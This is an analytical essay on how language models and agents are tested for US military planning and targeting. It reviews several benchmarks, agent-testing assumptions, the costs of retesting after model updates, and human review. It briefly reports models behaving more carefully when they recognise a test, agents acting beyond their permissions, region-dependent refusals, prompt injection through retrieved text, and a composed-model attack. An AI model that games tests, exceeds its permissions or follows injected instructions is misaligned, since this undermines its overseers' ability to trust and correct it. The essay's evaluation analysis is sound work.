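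Whether a score should have that role depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. A sergeant can measure a recruit's height with a tape, but nobody can measure "planning ability" or "legal judgement" that directly.

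*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Scores should correlate strongly between tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less between tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a law-of-war test closely tracked their scores on a trivia quiz, the law test would probably be measuring general knowledge. Predictive validity, the degree to which scores predict later performance in real work, matters most in deciding whether to field a model.

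### From a score to a fielding decision

Suppose a vendor reports that a model scored 95% on a test of the law of war, and an official concludes that the model can advise a targeting cell. That conclusion depends on four inferences, each of which can be wrong.

| Step | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It got 95% on these questions, so it would get 95% on similar ones | The questions were new to the model | The training data contained them |
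| It can answer such questions, so it can do the work | Picking an answer resembles the work | The work means writing a plan from conflicting documents |
| It does well on average, so it is safe to use | All errors cost about the same | A few errors are grave |
| It behaved well in the test, so it will in the field | It behaves the same way in both | It recognises the test |

The first failure is contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. A model that answers 70% of new questions correctly will score 76% if a fifth of the test was in its training data and it gets all of those questions right. Contamination is hard to avoid when the questions come from public doctrine. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) wrote 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open questions from US military publications and a decade of defence news, then trained a model on other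 passages from the same sources. They rightly kept the test passages out of the training data, but a high score would still mainly show that the model has learned what public documents contain.

Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions. With three options, a model that can answer 70% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 80%. A bigger problem is that the question and its options reveal what to consider. An officer in a targeting cell first has to notice, without a prompt, that a building might be a hospital.

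An average score doesn't show how serious a model's mistakes are. Two models could each make 25 mistakes in 500 questions and both score 95%, even if one gets filing deadlines wrong and the other approves strikes on protected sites. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave more carefully during it than in ordinary use.

Even a flawless benchmark tests only the model by itself, which is one of the four levels of testing in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). Khlaaf and West object to general evaluations essentially because officials treat a benchmark score as if it covered the other three levels.

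### ARMOR 2025: knowing the rules

In May 2026, at a military communications conference in Bath, a Virginia Tech team presented *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models know the rules that bind US forces. The test draws on the department's Law of War Manual, a Marine Corps training text on the rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned clauses from these documents into multiple-choice questions with three options, and people checked every question against its source. The final set has 519 questions in twelve categories, such as proportionality and the treatment of detainees.

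The team tested 21 models, though its table of averages lists only 20. The models include GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, along with open models from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't answer, those scores correspond to about 72% and 93% of questions answered correctly without guessing. Refusals were rare, at most 9 of the 519 questions. The models did worst on questions about moral reasoning and detainees.

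Newer models have replaced nearly all the models in the table, which also omits Grok, available on GenAI.mil since August. Retesting might not reveal much, though, because the top nine models are within 1.5 percentage points of each other and the sampling error on a single score is about 1.8 points either way. If newer models score even higher, the test will barely distinguish between them.

Johns and colleagues conclude that using general-purpose models for military decision support without extra controls is "premature". They are probably right, but a test on which the best models score 95% is weak evidence for that conclusion. One of their reasons is that some models invent rules when they have to justify an action. The test recorded only the chosen option and any refusal, so its scores can't show whether models invent rules.

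They also propose the benchmark as a "gatekeeping mechanism" for buying models, which is a riskier use. One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians and asks which constraint applies. The correct option is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A model that picks this option has recognised the rule, but the question doesn't test whether it can estimate the harm and the advantage, which is the hard part in a targeting cell. Another question asks how an ethics official should respond to a request about a general's financial disclosure, and it counts as much towards its category's score as any other.

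Johns and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their limitations section, where they describe a strong score as evidence of competence on structured judgements, not of readiness for autonomous use. A buyer could reasonably reject a model for scoring 70%, but should conclude very little from a score of 95%.

### WARBENCH: recommending a course of action

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) tests models on tasks closer to military work. The benchmark contains 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. A model reads the situation and recommends what to do. The scenarios involve legal dilemmas, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. The team tested nine models in January and February 2026.

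| Group | Models | Legally compliant decisions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% to 92% | 8% to 18% |
| Large open | DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 4 Maverick | 76% to 82% | 3% to 5% |
| Small | Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B | 31% to 39% | 1% to 2% |
| Small, compressed to 4 bits | The same three | 8% to 15% | Not given |

(Compression stores each of a model's internal numbers in fewer bits, here 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller computer.)

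Three experts in military law broke principles such as proportionality into checklists for scoring legal violations. Three language models (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) then applied the checklists to each recommendation, and the majority decided. All three were also among the models tested.

Li and colleagues checked this method against human experts on 27 scenarios. Five candidate judges agreed with the experts 89% of the time on average when they used the checklists, compared with 71% when they used their own legal judgement. The percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro imply that it wrongly flagged one of 13 lawful decisions and missed one of 14 unlawful ones. A judge with those error rates would give a model that complied 92% of the time a score of about 85%, a difference as large as the gap between Claude and Gemini. A majority vote removes some of these errors, but not those that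 the judges share, so the order of the top three is doubtful. The finding about small models is much more reliable, because errors of this size can't reduce a score from 92% to 31%.

The comparison of full and compressed models is the best-designed part of the study because the model and scenarios stay the same and only the precision changes. Compression reduced Llama 3.2's compliance from 31% to 7.5%. The original model's score doesn't apply to the compressed version, as with a vision model compressed to run on a drone. But Li and colleagues go too far when they call current small models "practically non-viable" for use in the field. They tested three models, two of them from 2024 and none with military training, against a five-second limit that few staff decisions need to meet.

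Newer versions have since replaced the closed models as well. Some of the weaknesses may persist in the newer versions, because they concern how models handle poor information. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for tactical quality with complete information, 0.74 when the team deleted 40% of the sentences, and 0.48 when it replaced 40% of the tactical details with contradictory reports. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the others rather than become more cautious. The five models that could reason step by step before answering complied an average of 3.8 percentage points more often when they did so.

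Three features of the design limit what the scores mean:

- The wars are historical, so models may have read about them. The stricter of two checks for memorised text works only on open models, and the closed ones scored highest.
- Experts in law designed the checklists for tactical quality too, although knowing when an attack is disproportionate is different from knowing how many troops it needs.
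- No officers took the test, so nobody knows if 92% compliance is better or worse than a tired human staff would manage.

The main conclusion, that current models aren't ready to make tactical decisions unsupervised, still has reasonable support for the models tested. Even the best one broke the law in about one in twelve decisions on a simplified version of the job. A low score on a fair test can justify holding a model back, because a model that fails the simple version probably can't do the full job alone. Passing the test wouldn't show that a model can do the full job, which contains difficulties the test left out. Khlaaf legitimately reasons from poor results when she argues, in an article on the AI Now Institute's website, that published evaluation results suggest the four companies' models would miss the usual defence thresholds.

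Refusal rates also differ between the two benchmarks. GPT-4o refused almost nothing in ARMOR, while GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the WARBENCH scenarios. These are different models, but the wording of the tests probably matters more. Johns and colleagues removed violent language from the ARMOR questions so that single words wouldn't trigger refusals, but a real request for targeting advice would contain those words. In WARBENCH, all the closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any similarly violent scenario from the former Soviet Union. A single refusal rate would hide the fact that whether a planning cell gets help can depend on its region.

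### MA-Bench: writing the analysis

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and most realistic of the three benchmarks. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and the Pentagon, published it with a partner firm in October 2026. It tests mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what problem it faces before anyone proposes a solution. For each of ten invented crises, the model receives ten to twelve documents, some of which conflict, and must write a brief of at most 3,000 words. A second model grades the briefs against a total of 1,257 pass/fail requirements that experts wrote.

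The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the relevant paragraph three times but wrote only "willing regional partners" instead of naming them. A fluent brief with an omission like this would pass most checks for false statements.

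These models are mostly newer and stronger than those that scored 95% on ARMOR. The two tests cover different skills, so the change from multiple choice to written work doesn't fully explain the drop to 62%. The drop still shows that a score on recognising rules is a poor guide to how well a model writes an analysis.

MA-Bench counts grave errors separately because an overall score can hide them. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same overall score, 0.485 and 0.481, but GPT-6 Astra made 3.1 listed mistakes per brief and Kimi K3 made 5.0. The count of the gravest mistakes is the least reliable number in the study. When four military planners and the grading model judged the same 22 cases, the model found a critical mistake in 10, while a majority of the planners found one in 2. MA-Bench attributes the disagreement to confusing wording, and thirteen items were corrected before the main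 test. Until someone repeats the comparison, a buyer shouldn't rely on the figure of about two critical mistakes per brief.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline, because a planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief. It is therefore unclear how the best model compares with an experienced staff, which might meet 65% or 95% of the requirements within the word limit.

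The version of the model also matters. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's fifty briefs, which lowered its score from 0.510 to 0.428. Vincent reports that the department has begun to deploy "military-tuned" versions of commercial models. These versions might refuse less and might also differ in ways that nobody has publicly measured. None of the three benchmark papers reports testing one.

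### Scale AI's framework and NIST's hidden data

CDAO tried to get its own tests in February 2024, when it gave Scale AI a one-year contract for a framework to test language models, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating* (2024). Department insiders were to write requests and reference answers, and several layers of review would confirm that each answer met the standard expected of someone in the military. Scale would keep these datasets from the models' developers, run existing models on them, and summarise the results in model cards. CDAO also wanted a warning when a model was operating outside the subjects it had been tested on.

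The plan was sound because the hidden questions would have dealt with contamination and the reviewed answers would have supplied the human standard that the public benchmarks lack. But no results appear to have been published. Ten months into the contract, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the problems of generative AI and didn't mention Scale's framework. The framework may exist on a classified network. Secrecy would make sense for the questions, but less so for the method, which other offices could reuse.

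Scale's business with the department kept growing. GovCon Wire describes a later agreement that lets department staff use the company's software to modify, test and deploy models on classified data. Scale also holds a $99.5 million Army contract, and it lists model development, testing and evaluation among the services the contract covers. It is the prime contractor for Thunderforge, a program to use AI in military planning. Because the firm behind MA-Bench also sells planning tools, there is good reason for others to repeat its results, and they can, since Scale released its documents, requirements and graded briefs. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers the company's latest benchmark for government, DualChem, which is meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

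NIST is a more neutral host. In its AI Technology Evaluation, data owners submit a dataset that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty (NIST, 2026, overview published July 24). NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but it launched with three and results from a single model. The three tests cover images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

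The department could submit its own dataset, such as supply documents with known errors. NIST protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, so the department could not include secret intelligence reports. Participation is voluntary, so a vendor that expects a poor score can decline.

Keeping test data hidden would fix only the first step in reasoning from a benchmark score to a decision to field a system. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on its tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate draft from August 2026, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests". The reasoning behind that method is close to the argument for approving one use at a time.

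### What a deciding study would have to show

None of ARMOR, WARBENCH and MA-Bench compares its scores with how well a unit performed in an exercise. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that experts would have to rate whole briefs against the source documents even to show that a higher score means a better brief.

Researchers could use a planning exercise at a war college to test whether benchmark scores predict performance. They would choose about twelve models with widely spread scores and assign them at random to small planning cells, leaving some cells without a model. Umpires who didn't know which model each cell had used would judge the results by measures fixed in advance, such as whether fuel reached the right units in time.

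The benchmark scores would first have to correlate with the umpires' results. With twelve models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models would also need a wide range of benchmark scores, because a group that all scored between 94% and 95% would show almost no correlation even if the benchmark were a good predictor in general. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in plan quality between two models, researchers would need about 64 cells for each model.

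Military benchmark scores might also correlate with exercise results simply because newer models tend to be better at everything. The benchmark would be worth using only if it predicted those results better than a general benchmark or the model's release date does. A cutoff score would also have to separate models that meet the exercise standard from those that don't. Suppose six of the twelve models score above the cutoff and five of them meet the standard, while only one of the other six does. The benchmark would then be useful for drawing up a shortlist, but one of the six models that passed it would still fail in the exercise.

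Rare, grave errors are the hardest to test for. If a model makes one in 1% of its plans, a set of 50 plans will contain none about 61% of the time, so an ordinary exercise can't confirm that a model with a good score rarely makes them. Researchers would have to add several hundred shorter trials built around situations where such errors are likely, and check whether the benchmark identifies the models that fail them. They would then need to repeat the study with a different kind of work, because a score that predicts good mission analysis might not predict performance on fuel orders.

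## Does test evidence hold for agents and after model updates?

Even a test that predicted military performance well would apply only to the system tested. An agent with memory can behave differently a week later because of what it has stored since the test. The vendor may also replace the agent's underlying model within a month.

The Department of War already plans to use agents in command decisions. On June 25, 2026, it launched Agent Network, one of the seven lead projects in Hegseth's AI strategy. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". CDAO leads the project with the military commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The software builds on work by Palantir, which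 makes the Maven Smart System, and by Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates AI tools. The agents don't select or strike targets on their own, and commanders still make every decision.

The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It named no measure, threshold or test organisation, and the only aspect of performance it described was speed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. Outsiders may find it hard to learn how the testing goes. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want CDAO (now the Super Intelligence Office) to publish more, as it once did.

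### What ordinary tests assume

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing test methods could support a promise like the one for Agent Network. Their paper, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, came out of a research program run by the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. They screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. They then identified the assumptions behind each one about the system under test. They kept only assumptions that a document stated or directly implied, and ended up with eight in four groups.

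| Group | What ordinary tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide the possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It puts together new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to search |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | It may gain tools or helper agents after approval |
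| Stability | Repeated trials are independent results of one stable process | Small differences grow from step to step, and memory links one run to the next |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes while its version number doesn't |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It can reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that no specification describes |
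| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and intervene in time | It may act too fast and too often |

Specifiability means testers can describe a system well enough beforehand to derive tests from the description. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent recommends which units to move as a campaign develops. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" and tests only the first would approve the whole class, even though the second move leaves the main force without cover when it is most vulnerable.

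A careful tester could catch this error by putting units that protect an attack in a separate class, but somebody has to think of each such class. Testers know which units and data the agent can use, but they can't list everything it might propose. With 40 units and ten possible tasks, there are already 10⁴⁰ ways to assign one task to each unit.

The agent's freedom to choose its sources also makes test results harder to interpret. For example, the agent may use different sensors in bad weather, so poor advice could result from either the weather or its choice of sensors. Text it retrieves can also contain hostile instructions that a format check won't detect.

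The hardest thing to test is whether the agent has understood the objective. In another scenario, an agent coordinates strategic, operational and tactical headquarters and reorders their priorities as the situation changes. It might move fuel from a northern brigade to a southern one because new intelligence shows the enemy turning south, in which case the commander would approve. Or it may have misread "prepare to support the south" as an order to start at once. The output is identical either way, and lower headquarters change their plans to match it. A tester who sees only the output can't tell a justified change of priorities from a misreading of the commander's intent.

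Testers can partly separate the two explanations by running the case with and without the new intelligence. If the agent moves the fuel both times, the intelligence wasn't the reason. This works on a test range, where testers control the inputs. During operations, an officer would have to infer the reason from the agent's logs. Richard and colleagues caution that logs show which records an agent used but not which of them caused the change. They also found no accepted standard for recognising goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned objective.

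An agent's memory can change its behavior even when nobody changes its software, so the usual rule of retesting after software changes is not enough. An agent that keeps a picture of the battlefield from one shift to the next also keeps its own earlier guesses. If it starts treating a guess as a sighting, its advice may get worse while the configuration records show no change. The department could freeze the memory to keep the test results valid, but the agent would then lose much of its usefulness.

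Testers can't estimate how well agents will work together by multiplying their individual success rates. That method worked, at least roughly, when one vision model passed its detections to another, because the first model's output had a fixed form. Agents exchange instructions and summaries in ordinary language. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which each of two models gave unsafe output in less than 3% of attacks, but an attacker who combined the two succeeded 43% of the time. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the figure doesn't predict how a military system would behave, but it does show that two components can each pass a safety test and still be unsafe together.

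### Claims that testing can still support

From the first three groups of assumptions, the study derives ten claims that an assurance case might make about an agent. (It leaves supervision by operators to future research.) Public evidence doesn't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". With mature methods, testers might still support narrower claims of four kinds:

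- The agent works acceptably in one stated role and setting, such as proposing fuel movements for one division.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan from the steps that led to it, even when the final answer looks fine.
- Software checks the most serious actions against written rules before the agent can carry them out.
- Testers know how much the agent's results normally vary when it repeats the same task.

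The first of these comes from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, weather and speeds the car is designed for. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance, and an enemy will try to push the agent into conditions the description doesn't cover. The third would have prevented the dangerous move in the scenario, with a rule that no unit screening the main attack may move in the six hours before the attack without an officer's approval. Nobody can write a similar rule for "follows the commander's intent", because software can't check a goal that vague.

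Testers establish normal variation by running one task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. They can then treat a result outside the usual range as a sign of change. They need this baseline because differences between runs can be larger than the effect they are looking for. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

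This is close to approving one bounded use at a time, but Richard and colleagues would also collect part of the evidence after fielding. Test results would have an expiry date, and a named official would be responsible for each remaining doubt. One way to collect evidence after fielding is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it a sample of the live inputs and compare its output with the fielded agent's. If the outputs increasingly differ, the fielded agent's memory is a likely cause. This method requires the vendor to keep the old model running.

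The number 240 makes the study seem better supported than it is. Its sources are public, so classified programs may have solved some of these problems, and official documents record little of what skilled testers do. The researchers inferred the weaknesses by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods, without running experiments. They also conducted a dozen interviews with people they found through personal contacts. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

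The study makes a persuasive case that the argument from test results to fielded behaviour has gaps, but it can't show how large they are. Their size probably varies a great deal. An agent that fills in travel forms with two tools and no memory gives little reason to doubt the eight assumptions, while an agent that proposes targets from dozens of changing sources could give reason to doubt all of them.

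### From single answers to whole trajectories

For the summariser, testers could grade one output at a time. An agent produces a trajectory, the full sequence of steps it takes in pursuing a goal. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and needs 50 steps, the probability of a run without errors is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61%, provided the errors are independent. For 95% of runs to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

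Each step an agent takes starts from the result of the previous step, so the agent's errors aren't independent. The table uses invented error rates to illustrate how much this can matter.

| How errors occur over 50 steps | Runs without a lasting error | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in 1% of steps | 61% | Most failed runs contain a single error |
| In 0.1% of steps in nine runs out of ten, and in 9.1% of steps in the tenth | 86% | The hard runs average four or five errors each |
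| In 1% of steps until the first error, then in 20% | 61% | An error at step 10 leads to about eight more |
| In 1% of steps, but the agent repairs nine errors in ten | 95% | Repairs take extra time |

A tester who checked single steps, each from a correct starting point, could measure 99% reliability in all four cases. Only complete runs would show how the cases differ. The 61% figure is therefore a reason for caution about long tasks, but it shouldn't be used to forecast how any particular agent will perform.

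Testers have to examine the steps an agent takes as well as the final result. An agent might produce a sound fuel plan after opening a database it had no permission to use, or after deleting a file that another office needed. A test of 299 runs with 50 steps each contains 14,950 steps. Reading them at one minute a step takes about 250 hours, not including the time needed to judge the final plans.

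An agent's memory can also reduce the effective sample size of a test. Suppose testers run the 299 trials in 13 sessions of 23, and the agent remembers earlier trials within a session. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same session, the 299 trials provide about as much information as 93 independent ones. A perfect score would then support an upper limit of roughly 3% on the failure rate, instead of 1%. Clearing the memory before every trial would restore the sample size, but the agent would no longer be tested as it is used in service.

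### New models within 30 days

A new model can invalidate test results even for a tool with no memory. In his strategy, Hegseth tells CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Courtney finds that security authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he examined. If a vendor released a model every month, a version would be three to six releases old by the time it was approved.

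Another difficulty for the Army is that approval for its main network doesn't cover computers in the field. The Barrier Removal Board can clear individual delays, but Courtney points out that it acts only after a problem arises. He sees more promise in authorizing GenAI.mil as a platform, so that each new model wouldn't need its own approval. This would probably save months of security work, but it wouldn't show whether a new model summarizes intelligence reports as well as the old one.

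The 30-day rule may leave more room for testing than its critics fear. It calls for an arrangement that "enables" deployment within 30 days, which needn't mean every tool must switch by then. The department could offer a new model in the chat window at once and keep the summariser on the approved version until the new one passes its test. For this to work, contracts would have to require vendors to keep old versions available and announce every change.

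### What retesting would cost

The summariser's test required 299 summaries without an omitted critical fact. Now take twenty uses with the same requirement and three suppliers, as on GenAI.mil, each of which releases a new model every month. If testers repeated every test for every release, they would have to grade

299 × 20 × 3 × 12 = 215,280

outputs a year. At an hour and a half each, that is full-time work for about 180 people.

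Approving each use on only one supplier's model would cut the total to 71,760, but an office would then have no tested replacement if the department dropped that supplier, as it dropped Anthropic. Three other methods reduce the work and keep tested replacements available.

| Method | What people still grade | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Cases where the old and new versions differ | Errors that both versions make |
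| Automated grading | Outputs that a grading model flags | Errors that the grading model misses |
| Risk-based retesting | Full tests only for serious uses and major updates | Unexpected failures after small updates or in minor uses |

In a paired comparison, the old and new versions summarise the same reports, so neither gets a harder set. Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in omissions from 1% to 2%. With separate samples, they need about 2,300 reports for each version. With the same reports, about 1,100 are enough if both versions mostly fail on the same ones. Detecting a small change still takes far more reports than the 299 needed to show that a nearly faultless tool stays under a limit.

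Most of the saving comes from grading fewer pairs of summaries. Software can pick out the pairs that differ in substance, and if a tenth of them do, people grade 110 pairs instead of 1,100. They can also reuse the lists of critical facts for reports from earlier tests, although new reports gradually stop resembling the old ones, which a vendor may have stored.

Comparing each version only with the previous one also allows performance to decline slowly. If each monthly version is allowed to be 0.25 percentage points worse than the last, a summariser that starts with a 1% omission rate could reach 4% within a year without failing a comparison. Testers can prevent this by comparing each release with the version they first approved. Richard and colleagues recommend a fixed reference for the same reason in software that monitors an agent in service.

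**Automated grading.** A language model can check each summary against the list of critical facts. If it catches 80% of omissions, each test needs 373 summaries, the same number as with human graders who miss a fifth of omissions. If it also wrongly flags 5% of good summaries, and 1% of all summaries omit a fact, it flags about 21 per test, and people check only those. Over a year of full retesting, human graders would check about 15,000 outputs instead of 215,280.

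The calculation depends on the grader still catching 80% of omissions. A new model may make a different kind of mistake that the grader misses, which seems more likely if the same company built both the model and the grader. Testers would have to plant known omissions after every update to measure the grader again.

The results that Richard and colleagues collected on using models to judge agents are not encouraging. In the first benchmark with expert labels, no judge did well on every kind of task. Verdicts changed when researchers reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning. In another experiment, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. An enemy who can influence the agent's text could exploit that weakness. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to sorting cases than to certifying a system,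 which is a sensible limit for now.

**Risk-based retesting.** With the looser 10% limit for the fifteen less serious uses, a round of tests needs 1,930 outputs, so thirty-six rounds a year need 69,480. Testers could reduce the number further by running the full round only for major releases. After a minor update, they could test just 59 outputs for each serious use, which is enough to test a 5% limit. If each supplier has three major releases and nine minor updates a year, the yearly total falls to 25,335, about 12% of the original.

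A summariser whose omission rate had doubled from 1% to 2% would still pass the short test 30% of the time. An update that a vendor considers minor may also have large effects. Khlaaf, for example, blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on a change that affected only its standing instructions.

The American regulator of medical devices lets manufacturers settle such choices in advance. Under its change control plans, a manufacturer can get approval for a limited range of future modifications along with the original device. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea. A plan for the summariser could list which updates need the short test, which need the full one, and which results would require the office to return to the old version. The department would then make these decisions before a new model arrived that everyone wanted to use.

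### Fewer overseers and a bill in Congress

An independent reviewer has to judge whether such shortcuts are sound. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46, which left nearly four systems on its oversight list for each person. DOT&E wouldn't grade summaries itself, but a test plan that relies on automated graders and partial retests takes more expertise to review than one that grades everything.

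Congress may write the 30-day goal into law. In the subcommittee text of May 2026, Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would direct CDAO to create a framework for deploying AI on shared platforms within 30 days of the AI's public release. The framework would include security tests and a registry of each system's version history and performance. The registry could become the best record of how updates affect a model, if someone measured performance separately for each use.

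Section 1512 also requires the framework to comply with existing testing rules, but those rules offer less protection for generative AI, which the department's AI testing manual excludes. The metrics that the section requires cover only how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update a system. CDAO could therefore report steady progress to Congress every year without saying whether the newer models made fewer mistakes.

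Section 1513 is better suited to agents. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions about the use of force, including planning and target development. The policies would need procedures for rapidly fielding a system after a "material" change to its software, model, data or operational context, with testing in proportion to the risk. The section doesn't define a material change. If an agent's accumulated memory counted as data, the policies could cover changes to that memory, which ordinary version control misses. Section 1501 would add a program for reporting AI incidents, which could supply the failure counts that tests before fielding can't.

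None of this appears to be law yet. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists Section 1512 in the version the committee approved by June, and the Office of the Speaker's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) announced the House vote on July 22. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) was still comparing the House bill with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee on October 15. No final text seems to have followed by early December, and the wording of all three sections may have changed since May.

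### How to find out how much retesting is enough

No public data seem to exist on how often an update makes an approved military use worse. To measure this, the department could choose one supplier and five serious uses, and run the full test on every release for a year. Monthly releases would require 60 tests and 17,940 graded outputs, a year's work for about 15 people. If none of the tests found a serious decline, the department could say with 95% confidence that one occurs in fewer than about 5% of such pairings of release and use.

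Even that conclusion may be too strong, because one bad release could harm all five uses at once. The effective sample might therefore be closer to 12 releases than to 60 separate cases. Twelve releases without a serious decline would only support an upper limit of about 22% on the rate of such declines. Adding the other two suppliers, or testing older releases that vendors still offer, would reduce the uncertainty faster than adding more uses.

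Knowing how often updates cause a serious decline would help decide which uses deserve a full test. One full test of the summariser takes about 450 hours. If 5% of updates caused a serious decline and the test reliably caught it, retesting would be worthwhile when the average such decline did more than 9,000 hours' worth of harm (450 ÷ 0.05). A decline in a newsletter tool would rarely do that much harm. A tool that helps decide where to send troops could do more with one mistake, though nobody can properly express such harm in hours.

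Testers should run the cheaper methods on the same releases, without knowing the results of the full tests. If the full tests found 18 serious declines and a cheaper method caught all 18, the department could claim with 95% confidence that the method catches at least 85% of them. Real declines may be too rare to provide 18 cases, so testers might have to add versions with deliberate faults. Those versions would provide weaker evidence, because a planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural one.

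For agents, the department also needs to know how quickly test results go out of date. Testers could approve an agent, let it work and accumulate memory, and repeat the original test on both the agent and a frozen copy after one, three and six months. If the fielded agent matched the copy after three months but did clearly worse after six, its approval should expire between three and six months after it was granted. Testers would have to repeat the comparison for agents with different tools and kinds of memory before using the same expiry period for all of them.

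## Can human review replace a missing success criterion?

The gaps in test evidence would matter less if a competent person checked every output before anyone acted on it. An experienced planner can often recognise a bad evacuation plan without being able to write down beforehand what a good one must contain. If so, the department can rely on the reviewer's judgement instead of a success criterion for open-ended work. Commanders already read their staffs' plans, question the people who wrote them, and approve the plans or send them back without scoring them against an answer key.

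In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on experience as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement. In close combat, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which. Ramos argues that AI only compares its inputs with learned patterns. Ramos accepts that weapons that pick and attack targets without direct human authorization may work over open ocean or at high altitude, but not in a city street.

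The same article describes a case in which human review failed. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed Ramos to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, but the platoon hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos took responsibility at once, which made it clear who was accountable for the mistake but didn't prevent it. Ramos concedes that software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome. The article bases its larger claim, that AI "structurally cannot replace" a person in such fighting, on an argument about what computers are, not on a comparison of error rates.

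### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Officials who promise human control usually cite the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This requirement leaves "appropriate" undefined and doesn't call for a person to approve each target.

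The 2023 revision kept the phrase unchanged, and CNAS (2023) calls it a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the department for not using the revision to make it clearer. One reason to keep the wording flexible is that a system that shoots down incoming missiles can't wait as long for a decision as a planner choosing next week's targets. But a tester can't pass or fail a system on "appropriate" until somebody defines the word for that system.

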